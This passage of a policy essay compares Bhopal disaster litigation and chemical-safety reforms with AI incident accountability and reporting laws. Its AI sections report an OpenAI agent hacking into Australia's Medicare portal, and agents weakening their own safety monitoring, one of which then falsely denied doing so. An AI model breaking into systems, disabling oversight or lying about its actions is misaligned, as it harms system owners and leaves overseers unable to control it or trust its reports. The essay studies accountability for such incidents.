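| A common later estimate of 3,500 deaths and 150,000 injuries | 153,500 | About $3,060 |
| Awards that Indian claims officials eventually made | About 574,000 | About $820 |

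The sum stayed the same while the number of recognised victims grew more than tenfold. The judges had approved the sum before officials assessed most of the claims, and many of the later awards were for injuries officials classed as minor. Individual payments differed from these averages, since bereaved families got more than people with slight injuries. The fund also earned interest and gained value in rupees as the currency fell, which allowed a further payment in 2004. Even so, Jasanoff put the relief at no more than $1,000 a person, far below the cost of a lifetime of chronic illness.

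Durkin and Felstiner's chapter title describes disaster litigation as "bad arithmetic" and less than the sum of its parts, which fits Bhopal. The Indian government settled hundreds of thousands of claims as one, for a sum that the victims had to live on. But separate claims might have produced even less. Most victims could not have paid for years in court, and Union Carbide's demand for details of individual claims shows how a defendant can use separate claims to cause delay.

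Rosencranz, Divan and Scott suggest, according to Tully's review in Times Higher Education, that the settlement troubled victims less than activists. This partly defends the settlement, since a family with medical bills may reasonably prefer a small payment now to a large one in ten years. But Cassels reported that the settlement astounded victims and activists alike. The government accepted a small sum on the victims' behalf and the court approved it for the sake of speed, but the victims still waited years for the money.

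### Criminal charges and later rulings

The settlement also ended the criminal cases, but the Supreme Court reopened them in October 1991 by cancelling the immunity from prosecution, while keeping the $470 million payment. Murphy-Medley attributes the reopening to a change of government. Warren Anderson, who had chaired Union Carbide, was charged with culpable homicide, and an Indian court declared him a fugitive.

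Jasanoff wrote that the Indian government did not press for Anderson's extradition. It did make a formal request in 2003, which the United States refused the next year, but a request made nineteen years after the leak does not suggest urgency. Abdul Jabbar, a survivors' leader, told Jasanoff that he wanted to see Anderson in jail "for one day, but at least for one day". Anderson died in 2014 without standing trial.

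In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted Union Carbide India and seven of its former managers, all Indians, of causing death by negligence. The men received two-year sentences and left on bail. Amid public anger, the Indian government asked the Supreme Court to reopen the settlement and make Union Carbide's successors pay roughly a billion dollars more. The Supreme Court refused in March 2023, saying the government had given no good reason for returning to the matter after two decades. It also criticised the government for never taking out the insurance for victims that the 1991 ruling had required.

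The waste at the site also became a public responsibility. In January 2025 the authorities moved about 337 tonnes of it to an incinerator at Pithampur, in the same state, despite protests by residents there. They finished burning it that summer.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into a web portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into Medicare's statistics service instead.

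Stone (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. The company was reviewing billions of past agent runs after its agents had attacked other platforms in July. It took another 30 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and sent the message to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused some of the delay, but OpenAI caused nearly all of it.

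The known harm was small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The government also found no sign of access to patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

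OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

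An apology is not a legal finding, and existing criminal law may not produce one. The obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained that an AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or someone in it had the necessary intent or knowledge, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw the hack. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still wanted a prosecution, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

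Walsh's point suggests negligence, and a government review proposed an offence based on something close to it. Under the "failure to prevent" offence described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a developer would commit a crime if its model did harm that the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove a guilty mind. The proposal is more lenient than India's absolute liability because a careful developer would have a defence, but it carries criminal penalties, while the Indian doctrine provides only compensation. It would come too late to cover the June breach. When reporters asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, Albanese gave no direct answer.

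The breach resembles Bhopal in that a foreign company's technology caused harm in a country that had no part in designing it, and the company held most of the evidence. But responsibility was easier to assign because OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so there was no subsidiary to blame. The victim was also a wealthy government that could summon an executive within a month. If the agent had harmed ten thousand private people in a poorer country, they would have had much less leverage.

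The comparison fails most clearly on physical presence. Union Carbide needed land, a licence and an Indian company to make pesticide in Bhopal, so officials had a plant to inspect beforehand, and assets to seize and managers to prosecute afterwards. An AI agent can reach a server in Australia from a computer abroad, and its developer needs no local plant, subsidiary or licence. Keenan's suggestion that India had weighed the plant's benefits against its risks also doesn't apply to Australia, which never agreed to the test and had nothing to gain from it.

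### Suing at home and naming a local defendant

Kenyan courts have dealt with one part of this problem, whether local judges have power over a foreign technology company. Content moderators in Nairobi who had been employed by a contractor sued Meta, which owns Facebook, over their working conditions and dismissal. Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against a foreign company that did not operate there. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in September 2024.

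In April 2025 the High Court also allowed a suit over violence in neighbouring Ethiopia to proceed. One of the plaintiffs, Abrham Meareg, says that Facebook's recommendation system spread posts targeting his father, a chemistry professor, before gunmen killed him in 2021. This case is closer to an AI incident because the claim concerns which posts an automated system promoted.

Union Carbide wanted the victims' home courts to hear the case in 1986, whereas Meta wanted to keep out of them, but both positions would have spared the defendant the court that the plaintiffs had chosen. The Kenyan rulings decide only who may hear the claims, and the plaintiffs still have to prove them. If they win, they may also have to collect from a company whose main assets are abroad. Keenan's condition that Union Carbide pay Indian judgments would have solved that problem for the Bhopal victims.

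The European Union has tried to settle in advance how victims can hold a foreign company to account. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, a firm that stores and ships the product may be liable instead.

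A rule like this would have helped at Bhopal, where the dispute over parent and subsidiary took years, but it would not have helped Australia, even if Australia had adopted it. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It does not compensate governments for the cost of investigating a break-in. OpenAI's agent was also an internal system that the company had not put on the market. A foreign developer that sells access directly over the internet may have no importer or warehouse, so its victims could depend on whether it has appointed a representative.

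Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news coverage. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to greater accountability. Whether anyone responded, and how, depended on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly. The database probably understates the problem, since incidents that no journalist reports are unlikely to enter it, and people whom the press ignores may also find it hard to get an answer from a company.

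## Changing the rules and checking that they work

The courts gave the people of Bhopal little, but the leak led governments to change their laws on hazardous chemicals. Five of the twelve chapters in the 1994 book are about these reforms. Jasanoff later observed that some of the most far-reaching changes came in the countries that produced the technology, not where people had died. It is harder to tell whether the new rules made anyone safer, but there is enough data on two of the American reforms to try.

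### Reforms in the United States, Europe and India

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It requires industrial plants to report their releases of listed chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs. Other parts of the Act make plants disclose what they store and help local officials plan for emergencies. These parts address the danger at Bhopal more directly, because the MIC there was stored in a tank until the night it escaped.

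A serious release at Union Carbide's West Virginia plant soon after Bhopal also pushed Congress to act. The EPA's history of the inventory described the two events as "incidents" at "sister" plants. Jasanoff objected that this made a catastrophe in India seem almost morally equivalent to a routine release in America. She also thought the law suited American civic epistemology, in which people place unusual trust in numbers.

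Roush (1994), in *Catastrophe and Control*, was more hopeful. He compared Bhopal with Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and two blackouts in the north-eastern United States, and argued that each disaster revealed information that citizens used to demand safer technology and a say in running it. His argument fits the United States after 1984 better than Bhopal, where the government withheld its medical research.

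The European Community had already adopted a directive on major industrial accidents in 1982, after a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy. It widened the directive after Bhopal and after a 1986 warehouse fire in Basel that poisoned the Rhine. The European rules, the subject of van Eijndhoven's chapter, are mainly meant to prevent rare accidents and tell neighbours what to do if one happens, whereas the American inventory mainly gives them information about what a plant emits in an ordinary year.

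India changed its laws too. The Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 gave the national government broad powers over pollution. Amendments to the Factories Act in 1987 required operators of hazardous plants to inform workers and nearby residents of the dangers. A 1991 law made operators carry insurance that pays victims without proof of fault, but it set the payment for a death at only 25,000 rupees, then roughly $1,000. These laws did not end fatal leaks. In May 2020, styrene vapour from a South Korean-owned plant in Visakhapatnam killed at least eleven people.

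None of these national laws dealt with how the hazard had reached Bhopal. Jasanoff (2003), in *Technologies of Humility*, noted that the chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk after the leak, but that nobody developed a method for assessing the transfer of technology between very different industrial cultures. International law addressed part of the problem. Under the rule of prior informed consent, a country can refuse shipments of listed hazardous chemicals before they arrive. Jasanoff (2009), in *Governing innovation*, counted this among the legal ideas that came from "the peripheries of power". But the rule doesn't cover plant designs, such as the one Union Carbide sent to Bhopal.

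### What falling releases can prove

The inventory should reduce emissions by putting pressure on companies. Managers have to estimate what their plant releases, neighbours and journalists compare the estimate with those from other plants, and the company cuts emissions to avoid bad publicity, lawsuits or stricter rules.

There is good evidence that people use the information. In 1998 the EPA extended the inventory to several more industries, including fossil-fuel power plants. *Toxic Assets* (2012) found that median house prices in the affected areas then fell by 2 to 3 per cent, even though the newly reported pollution came from industries that were already operating. But the fall in prices doesn't show that polluters changed their behaviour. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, concludes that persuasion and market pressure do not drive changes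 in environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules with legal consequences show the most promise.

The national totals don't show whether publication prevented pollution. According to EPA's *Trends in Releases*, total releases fell by 21 per cent from 2013 to 2022, but metal mines that put less waste on land contributed most to the decline. Production rates, raw materials and pollution controls also affect the total. EPA also reports that manufacturers' releases fell by 15 per cent between 2014 and 2023. Yet total releases have also risen while publication continued. Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*, reported that releases from all industries rose from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023.

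Some of the decline may not be real. A plant with at least ten full-time employees must report a chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise uses 10,000 pounds. A plant that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its releases then seem to drop to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to show that thresholds create artificial declines of this kind. The inventory also covers only plants in the United States, so a company that moved a dirty process overseas would lower the American total and might raise the world's.

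A proper test would compare plants that had to publish with similar plants that did not. This is difficult because the law that required publication also created most of the data.

### Responsible Care

But the inventory did let researchers test the chemical industry's own reform. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and Bhopal was the most prominent reason. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no target for emissions. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the programme's first decade the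 association expelled nobody for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members, using inventory data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted a plant as a poor performer if it emitted more than predicted. They found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than other companies.

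The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years, so a member could point to real progress while falling behind non-members. King and Lenox suggested that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike.

They acknowledged a weakness in their result. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company only with itself over time. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

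In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) also addressed the problem that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. They therefore looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but not the pollution at the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, but the pressure itself would not change what the Louisiana plant emits.

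Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the effect amounted to losing several years of progress. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, they found no average reduction in pollution per employee, and only some of their calculations showed an increase in air pollution, of 7 to 9 per cent. The method also fails if Dow's engineers in New Jersey pass on what they learn to colleagues in Louisiana. But none of these studies found that membership reduced pollution on average.

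Membership does, however, appear to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that it prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent on the same baseline. Even the smaller figure matters, because Bhopal was an accident, not routine pollution. Perhaps companies followed the safety codes more seriously because an explosion destroys their own property, while legal emissions mostly harm other people.

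King and Lenox had recommended that informed outsiders check on members and impose penalties. From 2005 the programme required third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Certification brought in outsiders but not necessarily penalties. King and Lenox's example of success was the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could pass its findings to a regulator with the power to shut down a reactor.

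### Who must report an AI incident

Laws on AI incident reporting are too new for studies like these, but their design already determines what anyone can learn from them later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Californian and European rules. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives New York's reporting deadline and the size of company the law covers.

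| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general systems | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
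| European Union, AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the member state where the incident happened | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |

California requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York has adopted the same definition. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Only this last category can include events that harmed nobody. The EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm but covers more kinds, including breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment.

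Under these definitions, an incident can embarrass a government without anyone having to report it. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified in California, because it caused no injury. Two cases in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) come closer to qualifying. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. Whether California would require a report depends on whether the agents' behaviour counts as deception and how far it increased the risk of a catastrophe, and the developer makes the first judgement on both.

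The reports mostly stay private. California exempts them from public records requests, though from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary each year. European authorities also have to protect confidential information. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the people harmed, although data-breach laws sometimes do. People outside the EU are in a particularly weak position under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, which sends reports to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. If the incident happened in India, no authority would receive the report.

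So far, the public has learnt more from voluntary disclosure. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These accounts name the company, which California's summary will not do. But OpenAI decides what to include and when, much as the members of Responsible Care assessed themselves.

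Illinois has gone further than California or New York in checking AI developers. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. The record of Responsible Care suggests that they will achieve little unless a company faces consequences for a bad result.

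### Why the numbers will be hard to compare

The Toxics Release Inventory covers a fixed list of chemicals and measures them in pounds, but AI incidents have no equivalent list or unit. Sidhu and colleagues found that some definitions include near misses while others require actual harm, and that none of the three laws defines the general term "incident". It is also unclear when one incident ends and another begins. If the same faulty model misleads a thousand people, one database could record a single incident while another records a thousand.

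OpenAI's 19 cases therefore can't show that its models are more dangerous than those of Anthropic, which has described fewer. The companies may use different criteria, run their agents for different lengths of time, or search their records with different care. A more careful search can make an AI company seem more dangerous, which is the opposite of the bias in the chemical data, where a plant can seem cleaner because it has stopped reporting.

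Aviation has handled this better. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) took it as a model for the AI Incident Database. Aviation authorities record a cockpit fire as an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and as an accident if it burns somebody, so they can learn from both. They can also divide deaths by passenger miles, and on that measure flying became 81 times safer between 1970 and 2019. But McGregor pointed out that aircraft all operate in much the same setting, while people use AI for almost anything. A system that translates posts, screens job applicants and writes software has no obvious equivalent of the passenger mile.

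Even with good data, researchers would struggle to repeat King and Lenox's test. Their sample included about 1,500 chemical companies, most of which had not joined the programme. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the largest do business in California, New York and Europe, so there may be no comparable group that the laws don't cover.

### The case against wide disclosure

There are good reasons to keep some reports private. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a system could help others do the same before the owner repairs it. Logs can reveal how a company builds its products and may contain users' private conversations. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has removed names. They also warn that a wider duty to report would burden companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read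 every report by hand. An agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may also miss a serious one.

Publicity can also harm the companies that search their records most thoroughly. Jasanoff, who favours openness, cited research showing that transparency can intensify a controversy, because each side uses the data to attack the other's position.

Most of these objections apply more to the details of an incident than to the fact that it happened. Security researchers already publish software flaws, often after a fix is available, and McGregor counted more than 141,000 in their shared public catalogue by 2020. The 1986 chemical law lets a plant withhold a substance's identity as a trade secret but still requires a report. An AI law could likewise require publication of the developer's name, the date, the type of harm and the country affected, but allow the technical account to be withheld.

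Over-reporting is a harder problem, since harms that look trivial individually can be serious when added together. A short form for near misses would reduce the work, though somebody would still have to look for patterns. Companies' automatic monitoring would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

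### Jasanoff's four questions and California's law

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff proposed four questions to ask of almost any undertaking that would alter society: what is its purpose (framing), who will be hurt (vulnerability), who benefits (distribution), and how can we know (learning)? Asking them of a law such as SB 53 can expose its assumptions.

California framed the problem as one of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition keeps the number of reports manageable and directs attention to the worst outcomes. But Jasanoff warned that a narrow frame produces a narrow solution, and gave the example of safety tests that examine one chemical at a time even though people are exposed to many. Under California's definition, a system that wrongly denies benefits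 to thousands of families may never cause a reportable incident.

Jasanoff criticised analysts of vulnerability who reduce people to statistics and ignore the history, place and social ties that affect how well they can withstand harm. SB 53 counts casualties without regard to who they are likely to be. It does let members of the public report incidents, which gives outsiders some part in identifying danger. But a person in Bhopal or Nairobi would have to realise that an AI system was involved and know that an emergency office in California accepts reports.

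SB 53 also benefits people unevenly. Developers get a confidential channel and a definition that excludes most of their failures, and Californians get an agency that can warn their government. People abroad use the same models but have no right to the same warning. Jasanoff wrote in 2009 that answerability to distant populations is often not on the policy agenda at all, and this is true of SB 53.

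Jasanoff takes learning to mean that a society can weigh rival explanations of its failures, including explanations from people without power. California officials will be able to weigh them using the full reports. Outsiders will have only the annual summary, which does not name developers, so they cannot check whether a developer that passed its Illinois audit had fewer incidents than one that failed.
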